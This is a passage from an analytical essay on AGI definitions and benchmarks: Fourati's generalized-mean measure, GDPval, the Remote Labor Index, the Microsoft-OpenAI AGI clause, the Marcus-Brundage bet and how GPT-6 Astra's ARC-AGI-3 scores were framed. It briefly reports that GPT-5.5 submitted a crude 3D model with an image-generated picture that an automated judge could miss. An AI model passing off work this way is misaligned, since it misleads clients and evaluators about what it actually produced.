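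Eros Innovation's *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026), a press release from one winner's employer, describes a test of metacognition called GAUGE. It measures whether a model can estimate how likely it is to be right, whether it changes its behavior when its confidence is low, and whether its estimates and behavior are connected. For example, a model might report low confidence in an answer but give it anyway when it could have declined. The team tried GAUGE on eight models from four families, but the press release does not give their scores. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by another entrant, zxsimon, describes developing a test that won a prize for executive functions. These tests could supply parts of a profile once people have taken them too.

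A percentile can also hide how consistent a system is. In November 2026, Google DeepMind launched Humanity's First Exam, a 544-prompt benchmark of consistency (Kelly, 2026, *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*). According to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026), it checks whether models answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time rather than just once. A model could be at the 90th percentile for reasoning and still fail such a test if it does very well on most attempts but makes mistakes on a few.

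The table compares how the three proposals set five of the parameters.

| Parameter | Morris and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task population | Non-physical tasks, not listed | Described tasks in ten domains | Ten faculties, with many tests still to come |
| Reference group | Adults with the relevant skill | A well-educated adult | Representative adults with a secondary education |
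| Level | Six levels, up to better than everyone | Full marks for AGI | A percentile, with no threshold for AGI |
| Aggregation | "Most" tasks | Average of ten domains | None across faculties |
| System boundary | Partly open | Search and long records don't replace memory | The whole system, including built-in tools |

### Can strength in one domain make up for weakness in another?

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest parts. But they calculate the AGI score as an average, which lets strong parts make up for weak ones. They note that a system could score 90% with no long-term memory storage, so they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

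*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) proposes a stricter way to combine the scores. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5's ten scores are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. Their ordinary average, or *arithmetic mean*, is 570/10 = 57. Their *geometric mean*, the tenth root of their product, is zero because one of the scores is zero.

Both are special cases of the *generalized mean*:

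M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores, and p controls how far a high score can make up for a low one. M(p) is the arithmetic mean when p = 1 and approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. As p falls further, M(p) moves towards the lowest score. Fourati prefers to average M(p) over all p from −1 to 1, so that the measure does not depend on a single choice of p.

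He reports a geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5, and 24 for the integrated measure. The geometric mean is above zero because he replaces any score of zero with one millionth (10^−6), called a *floor*, before calculating. His main formula uses scores from 0 to 100, and on that scale this floor would give a geometric mean of about 10. The published 16 fits the same floor on a scale from 0 to 1, which he uses in an appendix. He also starts from a slightly different profile, with a total of 58.

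The next table shows what happens to the 57-point profile with different floors. All values are rounded.

| Floor, in points out of 100 | Geometric mean | Integrated measure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22 |
| 0.000001 | 10 | 23 |
| 0.0001 | 15 | 23 |
| 0.01 | 24 | 25 |
| 1 | 39 | 36 |

Every tenfold reduction in the floor cuts the geometric mean by about 21%, because the tenth root of 10 is about 1.26. The geometric mean can therefore be almost any number between 0 and 39, depending on the floor, a constant unrelated to GPT-5. Fourati suggests that the floor could be the smallest competence a test can detect. But graders award whole points out of ten, so the smallest detectable step in a domain is 10 points out of 100 rather than a tiny fraction of a point.

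If a grader had given GPT-5 one point out of ten for memory storage instead of zero, its arithmetic mean would have risen from 57 to 58 and its geometric mean from 0 to 49. The geometric mean is therefore a poor choice for hand-graded scores, since it can depend mostly on whether a grader rounds a weak performance up or down.

The integrated measure is more stable, at about 22 or 23 for any tiny floor, but it depends heavily on the choice to average over p from −1 to 1. Without a floor, a single zero makes M(p) zero for every p from −1 to 0, which is half of that range. A system with perfect scores in nine domains and a zero in the tenth would get about 36, whereas it would get about 71 if the range were 0 to 1.

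Fourati supports his measure by comparing it with other benchmarks. GPT-5 scores 24 on his measure, which is closer than 57 or 58 to its ARC-AGI-2 scores of about 18% and 10% for two versions. GPT-4 scores 7 on his measure and about 6% on a set of hard language tasks. These similarities are weak evidence, because a benchmark's designers can lower every model's percentage by choosing harder questions. There is no reason to expect a valid measure of general intelligence to give the same number. A more informative test would check whether the measure ranks many models in the same order as their success in varied real work.

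Averaging also happens inside each domain. GPT-5 got 7 points for reasoning despite a zero for adaptation, the ability to work out an unstated rule from feedback. It got 4 for memory retrieval despite a zero for avoiding hallucinations. If a zero in any part made the whole domain zero, GPT-5 would score zero in seven of the ten domains, all except knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. Anyone who objects to averaging therefore has to decide below which level it is acceptable, because people can keep dividing an ability into smaller parts until one of them scores zero.

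Whether a zero on one ability should reduce the total score to zero depends on what the total is for. A person who can no longer form lasting memories cannot do most jobs without help, so a definition of AGI as the ability to do almost all human tasks should treat this as a severe failure, and a total of 90 would badly mislead an employer. But nobody would say that this person has no intelligence, so a total of zero would be wrong as a description of their mind.

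### The cost of requiring every domain

A simpler way to prevent compensation is to require a system to meet a minimum in every domain. This needs no geometric mean or floor, and excellent mathematics cannot make up for missing memory. But it makes errors in the tests matter much more.

Suppose a system meets the standard in all ten domains, but each test has only a 90% chance of showing this. If the errors are independent, the system has a 0.9^10, or about 35%, chance of passing all ten tests. With twenty domains, the chance falls to about 12%. For the system to have a 90% chance of passing all ten tests, each test would need about a 99% chance of showing that it meets the standard.

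Errors often have a common cause, such as a badly designed harness, which would raise the probability of passing above 35%. Repeating each test also helps. Allowing one failure raises the probability to about 74%, but that failure could be in long-term memory, which is the kind of gap the rule was supposed to catch. Evaluators could name a few domains in which no failure is acceptable, as long as they did so before seeing any results.

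By the same arithmetic, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all ten faculties if the faculties were unrelated. People's scores on different mental tests actually correlate at a little under 0.5. If every pair of faculties correlated at exactly 0.5 and the scores followed a bell curve, about one person in eleven would be above the median in all ten. So if a definition requires this of an AGI, roughly 90% of the people it compares the AGI with would not meet it.

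Burnell and colleagues describe a system that scores at or above the median in every faculty as matching at least half of their sample. This is true for each faculty separately, but not for all of them together. If a system were just above the median in every faculty, only about one person in eleven would score below it in all of them, and most of the others would beat it in at least one.

The profile can still be a reasonable standard for AGI. It could be useful to know when a system has no below-average faculty, even though the same is true of few people. But a defender could fairly object if someone calls this standard "human level" and then uses one weak faculty to show that a system falls short of it. Morris and colleagues make a similar point in defending a pass mark below 100%, because individual people are also inconsistent across tasks and still generally intelligent.

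### Do human tests keep their meaning for machines?

All of these calculations assume that domain scores mean the same thing for a machine as for a person, but GPT-4's results give reason to doubt this. In reading and writing, it got full marks for writing but zero for letters, which involves questions such as what letter is missing from "do_r". A person who couldn't answer that would almost certainly be unable to write a good essay, so the question is a quick check of literacy in people. GPT-4 failed it because language models receive text in chunks that often contain several letters, so they can have trouble with spelling even when they handle the meaning well.

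Tests of working memory have the opposite problem, because they may demand much less of a language model than of a person. Adding a number to a list and then reversing the list is hard for people because they must hold the numbers in mind, but a language model still has the list in the text it is processing. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks for the text-based part of this domain.

Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware and the network connection. In Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, speed counts for a tenth of the total, so a faster data center could raise a model's AGI score without changing what the model has learned. Hendrycks and colleagues note that GPT-5 often takes a long time to answer in its "thinking" mode. A fair profile would have to test reasoning and speed with the same settings, or it would combine the strengths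 of two different systems.

CHC theory treats two abilities as separate because some people are good at one and bad at the other. Models vary in different ways, and studies of a common factor among them disagree about how many dimensions their scores have, so the ten human domains may not be the natural way to divide up a machine's abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues use three domains for memory, but Burnell and colleagues use one because they think the division between long-term and short-term memory may be specific to humans. Averaging GPT-5's three memory scores into a single domain would raise its AGI score from 57% to about 65% without changing any of its answers.

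A defender of these definitions can reply that they are meant to compare machines with people, so they should use the abilities people have. A checklist of what an educated adult can do doesn't need to match a machine's internal structure. Almost every adult can remember yesterday's conversation, so a system that can't has failed to match them, whatever the reason.

This is a good defence of using human tests to find gaps, but a less convincing defence of using them to confirm abilities, because a pass is weaker evidence about a model's untested abilities than about a person's. Morris and colleagues want psychological tests checked for suitability before anyone uses them in an AGI benchmark, since many may lack construct validity for machines.

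Burnell and colleagues call for one such check. They expect a system that cannot plan to struggle with long, multi-step tasks, and one with poor social understanding to struggle with complicated interactions, but they say researchers still need to demonstrate these relationships. Researchers could give several systems the planning tests and then have each one organize a conference or manage a month of deliveries. If the systems with low planning scores did as well as those with high scores, the tests would not be measuring the kind of planning the work requires.

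## Definitions based on work and on agreed lists of tasks

Instead of using a planning test to predict whether a system could organize a conference, evaluators could ask the system to organize one. Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed something like this in 2005. Under his *employment test*, AI programs must be able to do the jobs people ordinarily do for pay, and the measure of progress is the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. Lecture slides by Nilsson list sample jobs including convention planner, receptionist, financial examiner, programmer, housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper.

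A definition based on work needs no theory of the mind. An employer can judge whether a conference took place, for example, without deciding whether memory is one faculty or three. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) describes this test as harder than Goertzel's proposal that a robot should enrol at a university, attend classes and earn a degree. A model that only produces text can't pass, because some jobs involve physical tasks such as cleaning a room or carrying shingles up a ladder.

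But a separate machine for each job would also pass, even if none of them could do a second job. Nilsson wanted general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs. Counting the jobs machines can do doesn't show whether anyone has built such a system.

### The terms in OpenAI's definition

The best-known definition of this type, in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a higher standard than Nilsson's, which requires only acceptable work. Each of the main terms in OpenAI's definition is open to interpretation.

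| Term | What it leaves open | Data that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Highly autonomous | Whether people may divide up the work, answer questions or correct mistakes | The number of times people step in per job, with a limit |
| Outperform | Whether quality, speed or cost counts, and which humans are the standard | Comparisons with a named group of workers on the same jobs, including time and cost |
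| Most | Whether to count jobs, tasks, hours or wages | Statistics on hours and pay for each kind of work, with a required share |
| Economically valuable | Whether unpaid care counts, and at what prices | A list of work with its value in a fixed year |

The year used to value the work matters because AI can change prices. Suppose people earn $60 billion from work that AI could do better and $40 billion from work it couldn't. AI then outperforms people at 60% of the work by value. If firms adopt AI and competition cuts the price of the first kind of work by 90%, that work is worth $6 billion. AI then outperforms people at $6 billion of $46 billion, or about 13%, of the work by value, although it has lost no ability. Without a fixed year, a system could stop counting as an AGI because its adoption had lowered the price of the work it does well.

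### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Two benchmarks come close to testing OpenAI's definition. One is OpenAI's own, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product. The tasks come from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's on the same task, and the model's score is the share of comparisons in which they rate its work as good or better.

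When OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score, 47%, and GPT-5 had 38.8%, as CoinGeek reported. GPT-4o, about 15 months older, scored 13.7%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. Because draws count in the model's favor, a model as good as the professionals would score above 50%. If 10% of the comparisons were draws, for example, it would score 55%.

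Artificial Analysis, an independent evaluator, now runs GDPval tasks on newer AI models. It ranks them with Elo ratings, which are also used in chess, according to LLM Stats' *GDPval-AA*. The difference between two ratings indicates how often one model's work would beat the other's, but not whether either model would beat a professional. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 60 for Claude Opus 5. Turn counts help in estimating costs, but they don't show which model's work was better.

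*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on whole freelance projects. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes the 240 projects, which came from freelancers on the website Upwork. Each has a client's brief, the input files, the professional's finished work, and a record of how long the work took and what it cost. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. In one project, the client wants a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone, plus realistic pictures of it in rose and yellow gold.

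Reviewers judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as satisfying the brief at least as well as the professional's. The share of projects that pass is the *automation rate*. The number of projects in the table is calculated from the published rate.

| Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.67% | 4 |
| Manus, the best agent at launch in October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
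| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The last three results come from a July 2026 update, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, and The Decoder reported Fable 5's result as 16.1%, but the index's pages now show 15.8%. If the projects were a random sample of freelance work, the 95% confidence interval for this result would be about 12% to 21%. Opus 4.8 leads GPT-5.5 by only five projects.

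The rise may be partly due to changes in the test conditions as well as to better models. At launch, agents could spend up to $30 per project. In the update, the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token. The agents also had up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent criticized their work so that they could revise it. The Center for AI Safety plans a more careful study of the effect of spending. Until then, it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the models themselves.

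#### Why the scores differ so much

GPT-5's score on GDPval was about 23 times its score on the Remote Labor Index, partly because the two test different kinds of work. GDPval includes finance and law, whereas many projects in the index require 3D models, video or audio. Early successes on the index included reports and data retrieval, so GPT-5 might have scored much higher if the index had contained more of these tasks.

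Another reason is that one bad part can make a whole project fail. Scale Labs found that 35.7% of failed projects had incomplete work, such as missing files or videos that ended too soon, and 17.6% had corrupt, empty or wrongly formatted files. If a model has a 38.8% chance of doing each part of a project acceptably, and the project has four independent parts, the model will do all four acceptably about 2.3% of the time. The parts of real projects aren't independent, but the example shows how a model could be useful for many tasks and still finish almost no projects.

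Another test of professional work has a similar gap within its own results. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which has 122 public tasks, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 77.4% but has a pass rate of 45.9%. GPT-6 Astra scores 73.1% and has a pass rate of 42.6%. The scores appear to include partial credit, which a client who needs a finished product might not give.

The choice of judge can also change the result. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the index and adjusted it to match human verdicts on earlier models. This judge then estimated GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9%, nearly three times the rate found by human judges. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to model a redesigned bathroom in 3D and produce realistic pictures of it. It made a crude 3D model and created the attractive picture with an image generator instead of from the model. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice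 this, and AI agents are still bad at operating such software. Patwardhan and colleagues also provide an automated grader, which agrees with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agree with each other.

Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement among the index's reviewers, but this is weak evidence that they could agree on which projects should pass. Nearly every project failed when the index launched, and two reviewers who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time.

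Of the two tests, the index is closer to the "highly autonomous" part of OpenAI's definition, because the agent has to deliver a finished project. GDPval is closer to "most economically valuable work", because its designers started from the largest sectors of the economy. Neither covers all of that work. The index leaves out physical labor, long-term evaluation and anything that requires talking to the client, such as tutoring. OpenAI has said it wants future tests to include more industries and interactive work.

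Even an agent with a high automation rate might not do "most" of the work by value. Half the projects in the index cost $200 or less, and together they are worth at most $24,000 of the total of about $144,000. An agent that completed only those projects would have an automation rate of about 50%, but would have done at most 17% of the work by value.

Evaluators also cannot assume that an agent that completes long projects will complete short ones. In the index, success rates did not fall as projects took professionals longer. Agents could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. METR's time horizon is based on the assumption that longer tasks are harder, so it fits this mixture of work poorly.

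### The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft

The definition of AGI affected Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology, which were supposed to end when AGI arrived. The companies' 2019 contract defined AGI in almost the same words as the Charter, according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). Only OpenAI's board could declare that AGI had arrived, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. OpenAI could therefore end Microsoft's rights through its own interpretation of a vague phrase.

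A later agreement, from 2023, reportedly added a profit figure. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a report by The Information, a technology news site that had seen documents for OpenAI's investors. The report said that AGI would require systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum profits the earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. In The Decoder's summary of the same report, the systems would have to generate those returns and also outperform humans at most commercially valuable work. The difference between the two accounts matters because a convincing forecast might establish an ability to generate $100 billion without showing that anyone had earned it.

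Profit is a poor indicator of generality under either reading. A company could earn $100 billion from one narrow product, such as a search engine that sells advertisements. If several companies had equally general systems, competition might push prices so low that none made much profit. The threshold also came from what investors could claim, not from a measure of intelligence. If they had negotiated half as much, the same systems would have needed only half the profit to qualify. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's plans from early 2023 included that return as a target for investments of about $13 billion. Such a target can be reasonable for an investor, but it doesn't measure what a model can do.

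OpenAI (2025) announced in October that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI, so OpenAI had a reason to want an early declaration and Microsoft a late one. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel confirmed AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would last until 2032 even if AGI arrived sooner.

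The panel would have made it harder for OpenAI to decide the question in its own favor. But The Decoder objected that the companies had not published the panel's criteria or named its members. Independent experts who disagree about what "most" or "outperform" means can still reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

The arrangement lasted about six months. On February 27, 2026, the companies said in a joint statement, quoted by Willison, that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged. On April 27, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) announced an amended agreement. OpenAI will now share revenue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and Microsoft has a non-exclusive license to models and products through 2032. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both conclude that the AGI condition is gone. They are inferring this, because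 OpenAI's announcement does not mention AGI or the panel, but it is hard to see what declaring AGI would still change under the published terms.

OpenAI's leaders had already shown little interest in a fixed definition. In 2025, chief executive Sam Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said they wanted a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and would "define what that means" at that point, according to The Decoder.

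### A bet between people who disagree

Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress, did the opposite. In Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they agreed on ten tasks before knowing the result:

1. Watch a new film, follow the plot, and summarize it without spoilers or inventions.
2. Read a new novel and reliably answer questions about its plot and characters.
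3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious hallucinations.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description or by working with a non-expert.
7. Write Pulitzer-caliber books with little or no human help.
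8. Write Oscar-caliber screenplays with little or no human help.
9. Make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries with little or no human help.
10. Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Brundage wins if AI systems can do at least eight of these by the end of 2027, as judged by a panel. Marcus then gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At these odds, Brundage would need about a 91% chance of winning to break even.

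Brundage can miss only two tasks under the pass rule, so even if AI does all the others, it must also do at least one of the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks for him to win. A reader commenting on Marcus and Brundage's announcement objected that these three require more than AGI, because few people could do them. The list combines two standards because it came from two of Marcus's essays, one about AGI and one about matching leading humans. The rule is more lenient about which systems count, since "AI systems", read literally, would allow eight different systems to do one task each.

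The panel's verdict is due after the end of 2027. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. They also gave a 99% chance that AI would be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions about it before 2030, and a 90% chance for the proofs. These forecasts predate the models of 2026, so they are a poor guide to how many tasks AI can do now.

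The list is an incomplete operational definition because it doesn't specify a success rate for "reliably", and people can disagree about what is Pulitzer-caliber. Both sides accepted the tasks and the pass rule in advance, so the list is a fair way to settle their bet. But it may not be a valid measure of general intelligence, since two people can agree on a bad sample of tasks. For example, a system could do eight of the ten tasks and still be unable to run an office for a week.

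### Ability, price and permission

The best argument for definitions based on work is that they concern something people need to know. Knowing what share of paid work AI can do helps a government plan for unemployment more than knowing AI's score in working memory. Clients also have a reason to notice mistakes in the work, because they have to use it.

However, whether AI replaces a worker depends on price as well as ability. Each attempt by Fable 5 on the Remote Labor Index had a budget of up to $150, and 15.8% of attempts succeeded. Each accepted project could therefore have cost as much as $950, including failed attempts, while the professional's work cost $633 on average. Many attempts didn't use the whole budget, and a client who could predict which projects would succeed would spend much less. If the model's price fell by half, AI could replace more freelancers without becoming more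 capable.

Law and custom also affect whether people adopt a system, as Narayanan and Kapoor's example of the medical researcher shows, so low adoption is weak evidence that the system lacks an ability. Tests such as GDPval partly avoid this problem by comparing finished work directly, but their results don't show how many people AI will replace.

Wide adoption is not good evidence of general ability either. The computer scientist Ernest Davis points out that a new technology often changes a process instead of doing what people did before. For example, online booking sites took over much of the work of travel agents, although the early ones couldn't hold a conversation or suggest a quiet beach. Customers searched for flights themselves, so the sites didn't need a travel agent's abilities.

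## How framing turns one result into opposite claims

Hardly anyone who argued about GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 used the definitions above. People on both sides mostly accepted its main test results. Within days of OpenAI releasing the model on September 3, the head of Nvidia announced that AGI had arrived, while the organization behind the most-discussed test said it was making no such claim. Such disagreements often come from *framing*, the choice of label, comparison and emphasis used to present a result.

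Misleading framing is harder to correct than a wrong number, because every figure in it can be accurate. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for Astra, compared with $4 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* calls this a 250% increase, but simple arithmetic shows it is 150%. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares Astra's score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the test made of unfamiliar games, with Sol's 7.8%. Both scores are accurate, but they come from different test conditions, which OpenAI hints at only in a footnote.

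Four choices shaped the argument about Astra: what to count as the system, which people to compare it with, which result to put first, and what to call it.

### One model, two scores

ARC Prize, which runs the test, tried Astra with two harnesses, which it describes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface. The model can carry notes forward but has to decide what to write down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and uses *compaction*, which means summarizing the record of a long game.

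Suppose a detective forgets everything overnight except what he wrote in a notebook. He might solve 63% of his cases this way, and nearly all with his memory intact. The first figure is useful for comparing him with other detectives who rely on notebooks, and the second for predicting how he would do with a normal memory. Similarly, the Standard harness is useful for comparing models under equal conditions, and the adapter shows what Astra can do with the memory features designed for it.

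| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, the reasoning setting made little difference. Business Standard attributes the gap between the harnesses to how much of its thinking Astra could retain, but this may be only part of the explanation. If "none" means Astra had almost no hidden reasoning to retain, most of the rise from 35.2% to 96.7% must have another cause, probably the way the adapter handles the game's history.

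OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness five weeks before Astra's release. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the harness deleted a model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

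That result is evidence against the headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The same two settings raised Sol's score only to 38.3%, even though Sol played easier games than the private ones on which Astra scored 99.9%. Astra's score therefore depended on both the harness and the model. The article also compares the two models fairly, 62.7% against 7.8%, and calls the difference an enormous jump. But that gap is 55 points, whereas the scores on OpenAI's launch page are 92 points apart.

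The Next Web also objects that an assembled system scored 99.9%, while OpenAI sells a model. OpenAI says it uses both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product, so users of those products get something like the assembled system. The objection is stronger for developers who build on the model without these settings.

In a third setup, Astra could also write and run code, and it built a maze solver for one game and small software libraries for others. The consultancy Forrester, which counts tool-building among its criteria for AGI, mentions these libraries in the same sentence as the 62.7%, as if Astra had written them under the Standard harness. ARC Prize warns that its human testers could not run code, so the third setup measures the model and its tools together.

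### Below human level and above it

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but OpenAI estimated in July that the average human tester scored 48%. Both figures can be true, because ARC Prize's describes what a group of people can solve collectively, while OpenAI's describes how a typical member scores.

The 100% requires only that two players solve each game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the designers revised or excluded games that were too difficult, so the 100% partly reflects which games they kept. Its results for the 25 public games add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 plays, or 42%. All ten people who played one game solved it, but only two of the 14 who played another did. If each player has a 42% chance of solving a game, the probability that at least two out of ten will solve it is about 96%. A group can therefore solve nearly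 every game even if most individual attempts fail.

OpenAI's 48% is an estimate of people's average score under the benchmark's rules, not the share of games they solved. OpenAI had a reason to prefer this comparison, because Sol's 38.3% looks much better next to 48% than next to 100%. But the estimate is plausible, given that people solved 42% of the games completely.

Astra's 62.7% is below or above human level, depending on which figure we compare it with. It is far below 100%, but about 15 points above the average tester's 48%, even without OpenAI's adapter. The comparison with testers is rough, because their 48% probably comes from the public games, whose logs ARC Prize published, while Astra played harder private ones. People would probably score lower on the private games, so a fairer comparison might increase Astra's lead.

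The testing conditions also affected people's scores. People had 90 minutes for about nine games, or about ten minutes each, while Astra lost no points for thinking longer. People also earned a $5 bonus for each game they solved. Some who gave up might have finished with more time or a bigger bonus.

ARC Prize also found that Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The median excludes unfinished attempts, so beating it is harder than it sounds. If half the testers finish a level, someone who beats the median finisher has done better than three quarters of all testers.

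This finding comes from the adapter at the maximum reasoning setting, so it doesn't show how efficiently Astra plays under the Standard harness. But the adapter is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with people, because the human testers could also remember their thoughts between moves.

Even the cost of a human player depends on what we count. ARC Prize paid its testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. It also calculated that the energy a brain uses during one game would cost about 0.067 cents as electricity. The first figure is about 19,000 times the second, and someone comparing Astra's costs with a person's could defend using either figure.

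### Which result comes first

OpenAI's launch page mentions the 99.9% in its second paragraph, along with 98% on a set of very hard mathematics problems and 100% on a test of exploiting software flaws. Less flattering results appear much further down the page. On an index from Artificial Analysis that combines many tests, Astra scored 61.2, compared with 60.9 for Sol and 65.7 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult academic test, it scored 57.2%, compared with 65.0% for Fable 5.1. Someone who reads only the opening would not learn that Astra was behind a competitor on some tests.

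TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* noted that results for one of OpenAI's own benchmarks of economic work were missing. The omission matters because OpenAI's Charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work. Live Science reported that Astra ranked below Sol on Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval.

Journalists also had to choose which score to emphasize. On launch day, Buntz (2026) put the lower score first in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. The Next Web's first report compared 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% and, as the site later acknowledged, did not mention the harness.

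Critics can also overstate their case with accurate numbers. Live Science writes that Artificial Analysis's findings "contradict" OpenAI's results, but both can be true because a model can become much better at unfamiliar games and barely improve on an average of other tests. OpenAI's page includes nearly the same index scores.

Astra's hallucination rate was 4.2% on OpenAI's internal test and 51% on one by Artificial Analysis. Sol's rates were 12.2% and 92%, so Astra was a large improvement on both tests. A supporter can accurately quote the 4.2% and a critic the 51%. We would need to know what questions are in the tests to judge which result is closer to everyday use. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, found that OpenAI's documentation for its test did not even include the number of questions.

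### What each speaker meant by AGI

Most of the public statements about Astra depended on a definition the speaker left out. The table gives the definition each statement seems to rely on, based on what the speaker said or wrote elsewhere.

| Speaker | Statement | Likely definition of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI | "Welcome to the AGI era" | Can do almost any intellectual task on a computer |
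| Jensen Huang, head of Nvidia | "AGI has arrived" | Perhaps: can build a company worth $1 billion |
| ARC Prize | Does not claim that Astra is AGI | Can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently |
| Gary Marcus | Huang gave "no evidence and no definitions" | Copes flexibly with the real world |
| Forrester | AGI is here but "just barely competent" | Learns, collaborates and builds tools, at first under close supervision |

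Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report that Siegler quotes. The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) omits these hedges. It is also hard to think of a result that would disprove his own phrase, "AGI era", because an era can begin without any particular system being an AGI.

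His other remarks are more specific. Fortune (2026) reports that he linked the start of the AGI era to Astra's ability to operate a computer. Earlier in the year, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he said OpenAI was 70% to 80% of the way to AGI, which he described as AI that can do almost any intellectual task people use a computer for. OpenAI's own results are a reason to doubt that Astra meets that definition. It scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests multi-step business tasks. These may be harder than most computer work, but a system that can do almost any intellectual task on a computer should probably manage more than half of them.

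Huang gave no definition of AGI in his post. When he said in March that AGI was here, he was answering the podcaster Lex Fridman, who had proposed that an AGI would be able to start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang pointed out that Fridman "didn't say forever" (Fortune, 2026). He also conceded that 100,000 such agents would have no chance of building Nvidia. If he still had this definition in mind in September, the relevant evidence would be a company that Astra had built, and he mentioned none. Shortly before the post, he had called the term AGI effectively meaningless, according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’*.

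ARC Prize does define AGI, but its earlier language could make its position on Astra look like a retreat. When it released its data on human players, before Astra, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." Astra then beat the human baseline, and ARC Prize still declined to call it AGI. That is consistent with what the foundation said when it launched ARC-AGI-3, that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. If AGI means learning any skill as efficiently as a person, a system that fails at the games is not an AGI, but one that succeeds might still fail at the many tasks in life that lack the games' fixed rules and clear goals.

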